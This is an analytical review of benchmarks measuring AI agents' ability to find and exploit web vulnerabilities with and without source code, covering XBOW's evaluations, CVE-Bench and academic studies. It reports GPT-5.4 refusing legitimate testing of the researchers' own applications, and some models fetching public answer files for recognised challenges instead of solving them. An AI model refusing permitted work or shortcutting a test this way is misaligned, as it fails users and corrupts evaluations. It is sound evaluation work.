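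The agents identified the flaw themselves in 134 of the 250 trials, or 54%. After the researchers supplied the missing identifiers, the agents exploited the flaw in 142, or 57%. Yu and colleagues count 51 cases in which an agent failed to identify the flaw but exploited it once it knew the answer. They report these cases alongside the 250 trials but don't say whether all 51 came from those trials. If all 51 did, the agents would have succeeded in 142 − 51 = 91 trials without help and failed in 159, and supplying the identifier would have removed 51 of those failures, or about a third.

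| | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the flaw | 91 | 43 | 134 |
| Researchers supplied the identifier | 51 | 65 | 116 |
| Total | 142 | 108 | 250 |

In 43 of the remaining 108 failures, the agent identified the flaw by itself but couldn't exploit it. In the other 65, the agent couldn't identify the flaw, and couldn't exploit it even after being told what it was. Agents succeeded on 68% of the flaws they identified themselves and on 44% of those they had to be told about. So flaws that are hard to identify also tend to be hard to exploit, and an evaluator who assumed the two difficulties were unrelated would overestimate the benefit of better reconnaissance.

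The abstract suggests a larger effect because it compares results with and without a library of ready-made exploit templates. Its 90.0% success rate in exploitation comes from the best agent with the library, while its figure of about 50% in reconnaissance comes from agents without it. With the library, the best agent also identified 90.0% of the flaws. Without it, the two steps were about equally difficult, with success rates of 54% and 57%.

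The experiment also gives some evidence on whether models have different strengths at different steps. Yu and colleagues ran two of the agents with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on a larger set of 70 vulnerabilities. Without the templates, Gemini did better than GPT-5 at reconnaissance and at exploitation in both agents. This is consistent with the idea that one general ability determines performance at every step, but two models are too few to settle it.

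An identifier helps a model differently from source code because it can remind the model of published exploits, which is no use against a flaw that nobody has reported. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future tests reveal only the address, the input and the general type of flaw. *PentestEval* (2025) divides the work into smaller stages and gives the agent an expert's answer to each stage before it attempts the next.

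*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses hints similar to those Yu and colleagues propose. Its web test has 110 vulnerabilities, some previously undisclosed, in 15 real applications. At the first level, the agent gets only the application's address. At the second, it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and at the third, what type of flaw each one has. The best of the six systems, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the tasks with only the address and 33.0% with more concrete hints.

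The hints doubled the score but removed only about a fifth of the failures. The researchers had excluded flaws that a tester could exploit only with knowledge of the code, so the tasks the agent still failed were possible without it. Even with the hints, the agent had to find the right input and build a working exploit. Source code could help with both because it shows what the function does with each input, but neither experiment measures this benefit.

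## XBOW's comparisons of leading models with and without code

XBOW has compared newer models than those in the David and Gervais study on real web applications, with and without the code. It has a commercial interest in live testing. It advertises that its automated tests of live applications go deeper when a customer supplies documentation, accounts or source code, all of which are optional. In September 2026, it added a product that tests everything a company exposes to the internet without source code or accounts.

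Outside the company's own tests, XBOW's system reported 285 vulnerabilities on HackerOne, where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. It then became the first non-human to top the site's US leaderboard, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works with XBOW, attributed this success to checking findings with ordinary programs instead of language models.

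### A benchmark made of XBOW's own discoveries

XBOW keeps the benchmark for these comparisons private, unlike its public set of 104 challenges. The benchmark uses frozen open-source applications with flaws that XBOW had found itself. Ziegler (2026) explains in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* that XBOW tests every model it considers on the same applications. An agent has 80 actions to prove each flaw, and each action can be a single command or a long script that tries several things. In the white-box version, the agent has the code as well as the live site.

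Because the flaws were chosen this way, a miss rate of 10% means that an agent missed 10% of the flaws XBOW had already found. The same applications probably contain other flaws that XBOW never found, and the agent may miss a much larger share of those. A customer therefore can't assume that the agent would find 90% of the flaws in their application.

Scores also depend on the validator. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that XBOW had to update its validator after it wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's cross-site scripting exploits. Each wrongly accepted exploit lowers the measured miss rate. If an agent missed 13 of 100 flaws but the validator wrongly accepted its attempts at three of them, the measured miss rate would be 10%. More inventive models may also get more invalid exploits past the validator, which would exaggerate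 their lead.

### GPT-5.5 and the white-box ceiling

In April 2026, Ziegler reported the miss rates in this table. The odds of discovery follow from them.

| Model | Miss rate | Odds of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 4.6 to 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 9 to 1 |

GPT-5.5's odds of finding a flaw were six times GPT-5's and about twice Opus 4.6's. In June, Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 had become part of XBOW's product, and wrote that it had cut misses by 75% compared with GPT-5 and by 44% compared with Opus 4.6. These percentages follow from the April miss rates, so they aren't evidence from a second test.

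The April table's 40% miss rate for GPT-5 is surprisingly high. In August 2025, de Moor and Ziegler reported that XBOW's agent passed 79% of an internal benchmark with GPT-5, up from 55% with a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A 79% pass rate means a miss rate of 21%, about half the figure in the table. XBOW may have added harder flaws, lowered the limit on actions or changed the mix of runs with and without code. Percentages from different XBOW articles therefore aren't safe to compare, even for the same model.

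Ziegler doesn't say which setting the three miss rates describe, and they may combine both. He says that GPT-5.5 did better without the code than GPT-5 did with it. Assuming that the code helped GPT-5 at all, the results from worst to best are GPT-5 without code, GPT-5 with code, GPT-5.5 without code, and GPT-5.5 with code. Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 without code therefore improved results more than giving GPT-5 the code did. GPT-5.5 still ranks ahead of GPT-5 in both settings.

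XBOW later drew a broader conclusion from this result. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* quotes XBOW's mid-2026 report as saying that findings came from the ability to reach and prove a vulnerability on the running system, not from recognising patterns in the source. The comparison can't establish this, because GPT-5 also had the live site when it had the code, and GPT-5.5 is a newer model that improved in many ways at once. GPT-5.5 would have produced the same result if it had become better at exploring, proving flaws or reasoning in general.

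With the code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler declared the white-box benchmark dead. Once a model finds nearly every flaw, a better one has almost no room to score higher. Chance also becomes a bigger problem. If two models have miss rates *a* and *b*, and each gets one run per flaw, the number of flaws needed to tell them apart is roughly

7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)².

Distinguishing a model that misses 20% of flaws from one that misses 10% takes about 200 flaws. Distinguishing 2% from 1%, which is also a halving, takes about 2,300. These numbers come from the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Testing both models on the same flaws would reduce both numbers somewhat, but the second would still be far larger.

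The few failures that remain near the ceiling may have causes that no model could overcome, such as an application that doesn't start properly or a validator that rejects a valid exploit.

Models tend to reach the maximum score on a white-box test before they do on a black-box test of the same flaws, because the code makes the flaws easier to find. Models that differ clearly without the code can then get similar scores with it. Harder flaws might separate them again, so similar scores don't show that the code makes weaker models as good as stronger ones.

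### How far Mythos Preview is ahead

In May 2026, Ziegler reported that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when the models didn't have the code, and 55% fewer when they did. So the test was still hard enough to separate these two models when they had the code.

The two percentages alone don't show whether Mythos Preview has a bigger lead with the code. That depends on how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed in each setting and on how one measures a lead. Suppose that the April figure of 18% is the miss rate of Opus 4.6 without the code, and that its miss rate with the code is 8%, a figure invented for this example.

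| | Opus 4.6 misses | Mythos Preview misses | Lead in percentage points | Ratio of the odds of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without code | 18% | 10.4% | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| With code | 8% | 3.6% | 4.4 | 2.3 |

In this example, Mythos Preview leads by about eight flaws per hundred without the code and about four with it, but its lead in odds is larger with the code.

These conclusions don't depend much on the invented number. Let *b* be the miss rate of Opus 4.6 without the code and *w* its miss rate with it. The lead in percentage points is 0.42*b* without the code and 0.55*w* with it. The lead is larger with the code only if *w* is more than about 76% of *b*, that is, if the code removed less than a quarter of the misses. In the David and Gervais study, the code removed about half of the failures, and scores on XBOW's white-box test were close to the maximum. So the lead in points was probably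 smaller with the code.

For the odds, if Opus 4.6 misses a share *m* of the flaws and Mythos Preview misses *r* times as many, the ratio of their odds is

(1 − *rm*) / [*r*(1 − *m*)].

With the code, *r* is 0.45, so the odds ratio is at least 2.2 for any *m*. Without the code, *r* is 0.58, and the odds ratio reaches 2.2 only if Opus 4.6 missed at least 41% of the flaws. The miss rate reported in April was far lower, at 18%, so the lead in odds was almost certainly larger with the code.

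The difference in percentage points is the right measure for a customer who wants to know how many more flaws the better model will find. The odds are more useful for comparing the models' abilities, because they allow for how few flaws are left to gain when a model already finds most of them. By either measure, Mythos Preview is ahead of Opus 4.6 both with and without the code, though the size of its lead differs between the two settings.

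The larger relative gain with the code fits what XBOW's testers saw elsewhere. They gave Mythos Preview XBOW's own source code, and it found several weaknesses that the company wanted to fix. They rated it extremely powerful at auditing source code but less so at validating exploits. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* describes similar experiences among other early users. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the open-source tool Curl, said that Mythos found one minor flaw in its code along with several false positives. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false-positive rate of about 30% when it used Mythos and two other models on its products. Neither account measures the difference between testing with and without code, but both support XBOW's point that a convincing report from a strong model still needs checking.

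### What agents lose without the live site

XBOW also tested agents that had the code but not the live site. These agents did worse than agents with only the live site, even though every flaw in the set is visible in the code.

The scoring probably explains part of this. XBOW gives credit only for a working exploit, and an agent without the live site has to write one without seeing any of the site's responses. It may identify the flaw correctly but fail because it got an address slightly wrong or overlooked a login step. A source-code auditor would get full credit for the same diagnosis. In the David and Gervais study, agents with the code sometimes named the right flaw without proving it, even though they could try their exploits on the live service. If XBOW had counted correct diagnoses, the agents' scores would have dropped less without the live site, and possibly less than they did without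 the code.

XBOW's choice of flaws may have contributed too. Its system tests live sites, so its agents probably found most of these flaws by interacting with a running application. Flaws that human auditors had found by reading code might have produced a smaller loss, or the opposite result. But the benchmark leaves out flaws that come from configuration or deployment, for which live access should matter most. Losing live access might therefore hurt more on a customer's site than it did here.

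Ziegler acknowledges the commercial side, calling the result XBOW's "value proposition". I think the result is good evidence that agents need a live application to prove flaws, but weak evidence that live access matters more than code for finding them. The same article also praises Mythos Preview for source-code auditing, a service that competes with XBOW's, which counts in the article's favour.

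The comparison between models is harder to explain by the scoring or the choice of flaws, because these were the same for every model. Mythos Preview's performance fell a great deal when it had only the code and no live site, but the other models' performance fell even more. Its relative advantage over Opus 4.6 was 42% with only the live site and 55% with both the site and the code. Mythos Preview seems to be further ahead the more a test depends on reading code. This is the best evidence in XBOW's results that models differ in their particular strengths and not only in general ability.

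XBOW has also seen the reverse problem, a model that reasons at length but explores badly. De Moor and Ziegler describe an agent using DeepSeek R1, an early model trained to reason before answering, that reasoned for many minutes before sending its first request. It concluded that a particular feature was vulnerable and wrote an elaborate exploit, but every address in the exploit was wrong, and the agent could have looked them up if it had had the code.

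### Skills that matter only on a live site

XBOW separately tests some of the smaller skills that agents need on live sites, and the order of the models does change on these tests. An agent often has to log in through a browser, which requires clicking the right small button. In 200 cases from real login pages, Opus 4.6 clicked accurately in only 54.5%, while its successor Opus 4.7 did so in 98.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 97.5% on XBOW's test of this skill and logged in to target systems in about half as many steps as the next best model. Although Opus 4.6 had been one of the best models at finding flaws, XBOW avoided using it for logins.

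An agent on a live site also has to avoid damaging it. XBOW asked models to judge whether a script was safe to run, using borderline cases that its staff had labelled by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, was right in 90.1% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 81.2%, and Mythos Preview, the best of the three at reading code, in 77.8%. XBOW had optimised its instructions for Haiku, so Ziegler considers Opus 4.6 the fairer comparison for Mythos Preview. He found that Mythos Preview often applied the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their purpose.

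XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle of the AI Security* goes further and claims that different models are best at reconnaissance, writing exploits and validation. XBOW's product switches between models, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. The results for clicking and command safety support the general idea that models have different strengths, but they don't show that the best model for reconnaissance differs from the best for writing exploits. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro did better than GPT-5 at both reconnaissance and exploitation.

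### How the budget changes the order

The clearest reversals in XBOW's model rankings came from changing the type of budget. When XBOW tested Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the model found noticeably fewer flaws than earlier models in a fixed number of actions. Ziegler saw that Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took many small steps. With the same budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), Opus 4.7 found more flaws. It also did better when XBOW limited the running time of the agents' actions.

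Suppose one model writes 1,000 tokens per action and another writes 250. A limit of 80 actions would give the first model 80,000 tokens and the second 20,000. For this reason, XBOW left Opus 4.7 out of its main chart for Mythos Preview and tried changing the instructions to ask for more ambitious steps.

The size of the budget matters as well as the unit. Models can improve by finding flaws sooner, which a short test favours, or by finding flaws that earlier models never reached, which takes a long test to see. Ziegler writes that GPT-5.4 became faster and GPT-5.5 then went further.

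How Mythos Preview compares with GPT-5.5 depends on whether the comparison counts actions, output tokens or money. Both models needed fewer actions than Opus 4.6, and they differed only modestly from each other. When Ziegler compared the odds of discovery by output tokens, Mythos Preview was far ahead, but its advantage disappeared when he counted money. It had no public price at the time, but Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model. Ziegler concluded that other models could get more accuracy for less money if they ran longer, and that GPT-5.5 was often the better choice. Ford later called GPT-5.5 the most efficient model XBOW had tested at finding vulnerabilities.

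A cheaper model can win because it gets more attempts for the same money. If each attempt costs a fifth as much, it gets five attempts for the price of one. If those attempts were independent, it would need to succeed in only 37% of them to match an expensive model that succeeds 90% of the time. In practice, agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same targets, so the cheaper model needs a higher success rate than that. It also has to stay on track. Ziegler told CyberScoop that giving cheap models more time hadn't worked six months earlier, because open-source models got lost in long tasks.

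In July 2026, XBOW added several cheaper models. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* places Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 just below Opus 4.6. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as the best closed models of several months earlier. xAI's Grok 4.5 eventually solved about 93% of the benchmark. With about a dollar to spend, it solved around 75%, compared with 65% for the nearest alternatives.

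| Budget | Model with the best result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Mythos Preview, with GPT-5.5 fairly close | May 2026 |
| Actions, long runs | Grok 4.5, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | July 2026 |
| Output tokens | Mythos Preview, by a wide margin | May 2026 |
| A few cents | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 |
| About 1 to 10 dollars | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 |
| More than that | GPT-5.5, slightly | July 2026 |

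Price changes and technical fixes can alter rankings by cost even when the models stay the same. XBOW attributes much of Grok 4.5's advantage to its price, since it used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5. Muse Spark 1.1 did poorly per dollar mainly because its preview version rarely reused text it had already processed. Such reuse normally makes long runs cheaper.

These rankings may not hold when the models have the code. XBOW's comparison of cheaper models was mostly black-box, and XBOW notes that Mythos Preview, and to a lesser extent GPT-5.5, are especially good with the code. The article on Grok 4.5 doesn't state the setting. If its results were also mostly black-box, Mythos Preview might overtake Grok 4.5 in long runs when both have the code, but XBOW's published results don't show whether this happens.

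Whether the limit is set in output tokens or dollars may also matter more in white-box tests, because the model reads source code as input. Providers charge for that input, so a dollar limit counts it, but an output-token limit doesn't. An agent that reads a whole application before acting could look very efficient per output token and much less efficient per dollar.

### Results since the middle of 2026

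XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) combines the company's evaluations from January to July. CyberScoop's account of it repeats the main findings from the spring: the drop in misses from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5's success without the code, and the importance of live access. Because the report draws on XBOW's own work, it doesn't independently confirm the earlier articles.

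In September, XBOW tested Grok 4.7 and got mixed results until it separated them by harness. Inside Build, xAI's own harness, Grok 4.7 did substantially better than Grok 4.6. A model's place in XBOW's rankings may therefore depend on how well it suits XBOW's agents. Results for GPT-5 also differed in 2025. In OpenAI's tests, it was about as good at hacking exercises as its predecessor o3, but XBOW's agents improved greatly with it. De Moor and Ziegler don't dispute OpenAI's results and credit the difference to XBOW's harness.

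XBOW's autumn 2026 comparison, published in November, again concludes that the best model depends on how much the user is willing to spend. It also discusses what this means for attempts to restrict access to the most capable models.

### What outsiders cannot check

XBOW's articles don't report how many flaws the benchmark contains or how often each model attempted them. Without these numbers, it's impossible to tell how much of a difference is due to chance. If the benchmark had 50 flaws, Opus 4.6 would have missed nine and GPT-5.5 five, and a few lucky runs could account for the gap. By the formula above, reliably distinguishing miss rates of 18% and 10% takes about 290 flaws. The 42% and 55% reductions for Mythos Preview are uncertain for the same reason. The 55% figure is more uncertain because there are fewer misses to compare when agents have the code.

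Because the benchmark is private, models can't learn the answers from a published list. But the applications are open-source, and their developers may have described and fixed the flaws in public. Outsiders can't check whether the newer models were trained on this information, or whether the selection of flaws favours the kinds that XBOW's tools handle best.

XBOW also depends on the companies whose models it ranks for early access, which it had to GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.7. Wanting such access again gives XBOW a reason to avoid criticizing the models. This doesn't seem to have prevented criticism, as its articles on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 both report weaknesses.

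Some evidence comes from outside the benchmark, but only for older models. In August 2025, XBOW repeated a run on live HackerOne targets, replacing its earlier models with GPT-5, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many different targets in the same time. In another comparison on live targets, a single run with GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the earlier setup had found, while a single run of the earlier setup found only 23% of those that GPT-5 had found. These results suggest that the improvement wasn't limited to the benchmark, though XBOW also counted these results itself.

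## Academic benchmarks with different targets for each setting

XBOW tested agents on the same flaws with and without the code, as did David and Gervais. Some academic studies instead use different targets for their white-box and black-box tests. A lower black-box score in these studies could come from harder flaws, a longer task or stricter scoring, as well as from the missing code.

Rankings have the same problem. A model that leads only in the black-box half may be better at working without code, or it may just be better at long tasks. In the second case, it would also lead on the black-box applications if every model had the code.

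### Verdicts on single functions

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) uses different targets in its two halves. The authors build specialised security models under the name SuperIntel and conclude that security needs such models, so they have an interest in general models doing badly.

In the white-box half, a model reads a piece of code, usually a single function, decides whether it is vulnerable, and names the type of flaw. The code comes from a test set that *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) assembled from older collections in C, Java and Python. The results imply a sample of 78 vulnerable and 72 safe pieces.

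Precision is the share of a model's warnings that are right, and recall is the share of the flaws that it finds. The false-positive rate here is the share of safe code that the model flags. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel's defence model | 90.4% | 84.6% | 9.7% | 0.873 |
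| Codex 5.3 | 85.3% | 82.1% | 15.3% | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 89.7% | 27.8% | 0.811 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.2% | 91.0% | 36.1% | 0.774 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.9% | 92.3% | 43.1% | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 89.7% | 45.8% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.4% | 33.3% | 0.705 |

The reported F1 scores differ from the formula's results, which are 0.833 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.811 for Opus 4.7. The reported scores match an average of two F1 scores, one for spotting vulnerable code and one for spotting safe code. This average is a legitimate measure, but it makes the gap between the two models look larger.

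Dahiya and colleagues write that the general models systematically over-predict vulnerabilities. Most of them do, but Codex 5.3 flagged 75 pieces of code when 78 were vulnerable. SuperIntel's own model gave six more correct verdicts than Codex out of 150. GPT-5.4 came last, but it was the only general model that ran with reasoning switched off.

A bigger problem is that a verdict on a single function may not mean much. A model that sees only the function can't tell, for example, whether a central permission rule protects it. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, studied the most popular datasets of this kind and found that in almost all cases nobody could decide whether a function was vulnerable without knowing how the rest of the program calls it. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) therefore drops the yes-or-no verdict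 and has the model explain the conditions under which a function would be unsafe. Nie and colleagues removed some samples that lacked context, and their agent for whole projects also supplied the functions on three paths leading to the one under review.

A model can also get a high F1 by flagging code as vulnerable often. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave models pairs consisting of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) but barely with how often it judged both correctly (0.16). On the largest set, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven but judged only 11% of pairs correctly, because it flagged both versions in 82% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower F1 but judged 18%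 correctly.

This criticism applies less to the SuperIntel table. A model that flagged all 150 pieces of code would score 0.68 on the usual F1 but only 0.34 on the averaged version, because it would never label any code safe. The lack of context remains a problem, though, because the "white-box" models in this study had less information than an auditor with an application's source code.

### Five web applications

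The black-box half uses five web applications with 118 known flaws: an online shop, a project-management tool, a data service built on the query language GraphQL, a product catalogue and a bank. The agents had user accounts, so strictly this is a grey-box test. Dahiya and colleagues compared four approaches:

- **Plain prompting.** The agent gets the application's address and an instruction to look for flaws.
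- **Added tools.** The agent can also control a browser and use Burp Suite, a program for inspecting and repeating web requests.
- **Structured procedures.** Separate agents follow a written testing method for each type of flaw. The one for missing permission checks, for example, compares two accounts.
- **Programmed confirmation.** A model plans the tests, but ordinary program code decides whether a flaw is real.

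The table shows how many flaws each approach found. All rows but one come from what the paper calls "Claude Code runs".

| Approach | Shop (32) | Projects (21) | GraphQL (45) | Catalogue (13) | Bank (7) | All (118) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 17 (14%) |
| Added tools | 4 | 6 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 36 (31%) |
| Structured procedures | 22 | 15 | 32 | 9 | 5 | 83 (70%) |
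| Structured procedures, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 48 (41%) |
| Programmed confirmation | 18 | 12 | 27 | 7 | 4 | 68 (58%) |

These totals contradict the paper's abstract, which reports that general models find 4–8% of the flaws with plain prompting and 10–19% with added tools. In the table, the rates are 14% and 31%. The abstract's upper figures, 8% and 19%, match the combined results for only the shop and the project tool, where the agents found 4 of 53 flaws with plain prompting and 10 with added tools. The lower figures, 4% and 10%, match nothing in the table. The claim that structured procedures found four times as many flaws as added tools also fits only those two applications (37 flaws against 10). Across all five applications, the ratio is 2.3.

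Structured procedures still made a large difference, but part of that difference may come from extra information. The procedures start from the application's API specification, which lists the addresses the application responds to, while the plain agents, according to the paper, got only the target's address. The same team also built the applications and wrote a procedure for each type of flaw, so the method might do worse on software built by others.

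The abstract's conclusion is that "methodology, not scale" matters most, but the experiment doesn't vary model size. Its results also suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. The Claude Code runs found 47 more flaws with structured procedures than with added tools. With the same procedures, Gemini found 35 fewer flaws than Claude.

The table also leaves out false positives. Gemini reported 45 alongside its 48 real flaws, but the paper gives no count for the Claude Code runs. The paper says in one place that programmed confirmation can't produce false positives and in another that its false-positive rate is below 20%.

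### An apparent reversal

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on single functions, but with structured procedures it found far fewer flaws than the Claude Code runs. This is only weak evidence that a white-box test could lead a buyer to pick the wrong model for black-box work.

Gemini's white-box lead is only five correct verdicts in 150. Opus 4.7 caught one more flaw than Gemini but flagged six more pieces of safe code. Even if the models agreed on everything else, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to one about one time in eight.

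Claude Code's black-box lead is larger but less consistent. Gemini found more flaws in the catalogue and the bank, and the GraphQL service accounts for 22 of the 35 flaws by which it trailed overall. Gemini's advantage in F1 came from raising fewer false positives, but the black-box half counts only the flaws found. If the Claude Code runs produced many false positives, a measure like F1 would narrow their lead.

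The paper doesn't name the Claude model that produced the 83 findings, and Claude Code is a harness that can run several models. Gemini beat both Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in the white-box half, so the order would reverse with either one, but we can't tell how large the reversal was.

Even a solid reversal wouldn't show that access to code caused it. Dahiya and colleagues report that in longer runs Gemini lost track of the task and began testing addresses at random. A model with that weakness would probably struggle in a long white-box test too. Dahiya and colleagues designed the five applications for use with or without source code, so researchers could test whether access to code is the cause by running the same agents on them in both settings.

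### Refusals

Some models did not finish the black-box half. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs, saying it couldn't help with attacks on a real target, although the targets were test applications on the researchers' own machines. It stopped so often during the structured procedures that Dahiya and colleagues left it out of the complete runs. They also tried to test Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but the requests were repeatedly denied as a potential cybersecurity risk.

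GPT-5.4 does have a full set of white-box results, perhaps because judging a function looks less like an attack. Refusals can therefore create a gap between the two halves that is unrelated to skill. An agent that refuses in half its runs and finds 40% of the flaws in the rest will average 20%. That is the relevant figure for a customer who needs a test done, but it understates what the model could do if it didn't refuse. SuperIntel also has a stake in this, since it presents its own attack model as one that completes such work.

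### MAPTA and XBOW's public challenges

An earlier study with different targets tested MAPTA, a system that David and Gervais published in August 2025. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 80 of XBOW's 104 public challenges (76.9%) without seeing the code. Its success varied by type of flaw. It solved 11 of 13 challenges in which the server runs a visitor's input as part of a page template, 13 of 23 on cross-site scripting, and none of the three on blind SQL injection, where the application never displays the database's answer and the agent has to infer it from clues such as delays.

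The white-box half used ten open-source projects of 51,000 to 1.3 million lines, and MAPTA found its 19 vulnerabilities in six of them. Nobody knows how many flaws the ten projects contain, so there is no miss rate to compare with the 23.1% from the challenges. The harness also differed, with a single agent attempting the challenges and a coordinator, helper agents and a validation agent working on the projects. Testing cost an average of $3.67 per project and $0.21 per challenge, but the projects were much larger, so this is weak evidence about the cost of using source code.

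XBOW's 104 challenges, each a small web application with a hidden flag, have since become a common benchmark for black-box agents. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, explains that XBOW commissioned them from penetration-testing companies and gave them only a list of the types of flaw to cover. XBOW also had five professional testers attempt the challenges for 40 hours. The best solved 85%, the next best 59%, and all five together 87.5%. XBOW's own system matched the best tester's score in 28 minutes.

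The challenges were new at the time, so no model could have memorised the answers. When XBOW made them public in November 2024, Waisman asked developers to keep them out of training data and included a marker string to help.

By mid-2026, general coding agents could solve nearly all of them. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex, which has no special security features, through the full set twice with each of three models. It averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. MAPTA therefore scored about ten points higher than a plain agent with the same model, less than the 12.5 points Codex gained by switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt lowered its score.

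| System | Setting | Solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | Black-box | 80 | David and Gervais |
| Codex, GPT-5 | Black-box | 70 and 70 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Black-box | 84 and 82 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Black-box | 96 and 96 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Neo | Black-box | 98 | ProjectDiscovery |
| FireCompass | Black-box | 100, or 104 with retries | FireCompass |
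| Shannon Lite | White-box, hints removed | 100 | Shannon |
| Mako | Black-box | 104 | Narisetty and Kore |

The last four rows are developers' results for their own products, and small differences near the top mean little. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass but only 59 in both. FireCompass reached 104 by retrying the four challenges its agent had failed. In *Mako*, Narisetty and Kore (2026) describe a system that turned its failures on these same challenges into new tools and then tried again. They say a perfect score doesn't mean it would solve any target it hadn't seen.

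Shannon's agent had the source code but solved no more challenges than the best black-box agents. The code may still have helped, since Shannon's developers had removed hints from the challenges, while MAPTA's agents received the original descriptions, which sometimes hinted at the flaw. The scores were also so close to the maximum that the code could have improved them only slightly. Even black-box agents don't all attack identical copies, because about 40 of the challenges contain outdated software that each team has repaired in its own way.

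ProjectDiscovery, which sells the agent Neo, calls the set "largely saturated". It found that some open-source models recognised the challenges and tried to download the public files instead of attacking the application. It has since tested Neo on Argus, a newer set of 60 harder challenges. Neo solved 51 of them (85%) without access to the code, using a cheap model first and stronger ones where that failed. It ran out of its $20 budget on most of the other nine.

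## Tests of leading models by developers and outside evaluators

Developers of the leading models test them for hacking ability before release, and the results help decide which safeguards a model gets. OpenAI publishes its results in system cards, which describe how it tested a model and what protections it added. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Neither condition mentions source code, but most of the tests OpenAI based its judgement on give the model source code.

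### CVE-Bench and web applications

The main exception was *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on isolated copies of free, open-source web applications with 40 real vulnerabilities made public in May and June 2024. All 40 are rated critical, meaning they score at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. An agent gets the application's address and a list of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator, reading a secret table in the database or making the site stop responding. It passes if it achieves any of them. A program inside the target checks for the effect, so describing the flaw correctly is not enough to pass.

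The benchmark has two versions. In the "zero-day" version, the agent has to find the flaw itself. In the "one-day" version, it gets the official public description of the flaw. For example, the description of a flaw in a WordPress add-on for online courses identifies the add-on, the affected versions, and the problem, which is that several functions lack a permission check. With this description, an agent can look for a specific kind of flaw in roughly the right place, but it still has to find the functions and build a request that works.

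In 2025, the best agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws in five attempts when given a description of each flaw. An agent designed for hacking competitions exploited 2.5%, or one flaw in 40.

By February 2026, OpenAI's models could exploit most of the flaws without a description of them. OpenAI used the zero-day version for its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), withheld the source code and made the agent probe each application remotely. It ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in 87%. Each model had three runs per challenge, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, and OpenAI called the two models comparable.

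The six missing challenges can't explain the improvement since 2025. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six, its success rate would still have been about 77%, with one attempt instead of five. However, the flaws had been public for well over a year, so the model's training data may have included information about some of them.

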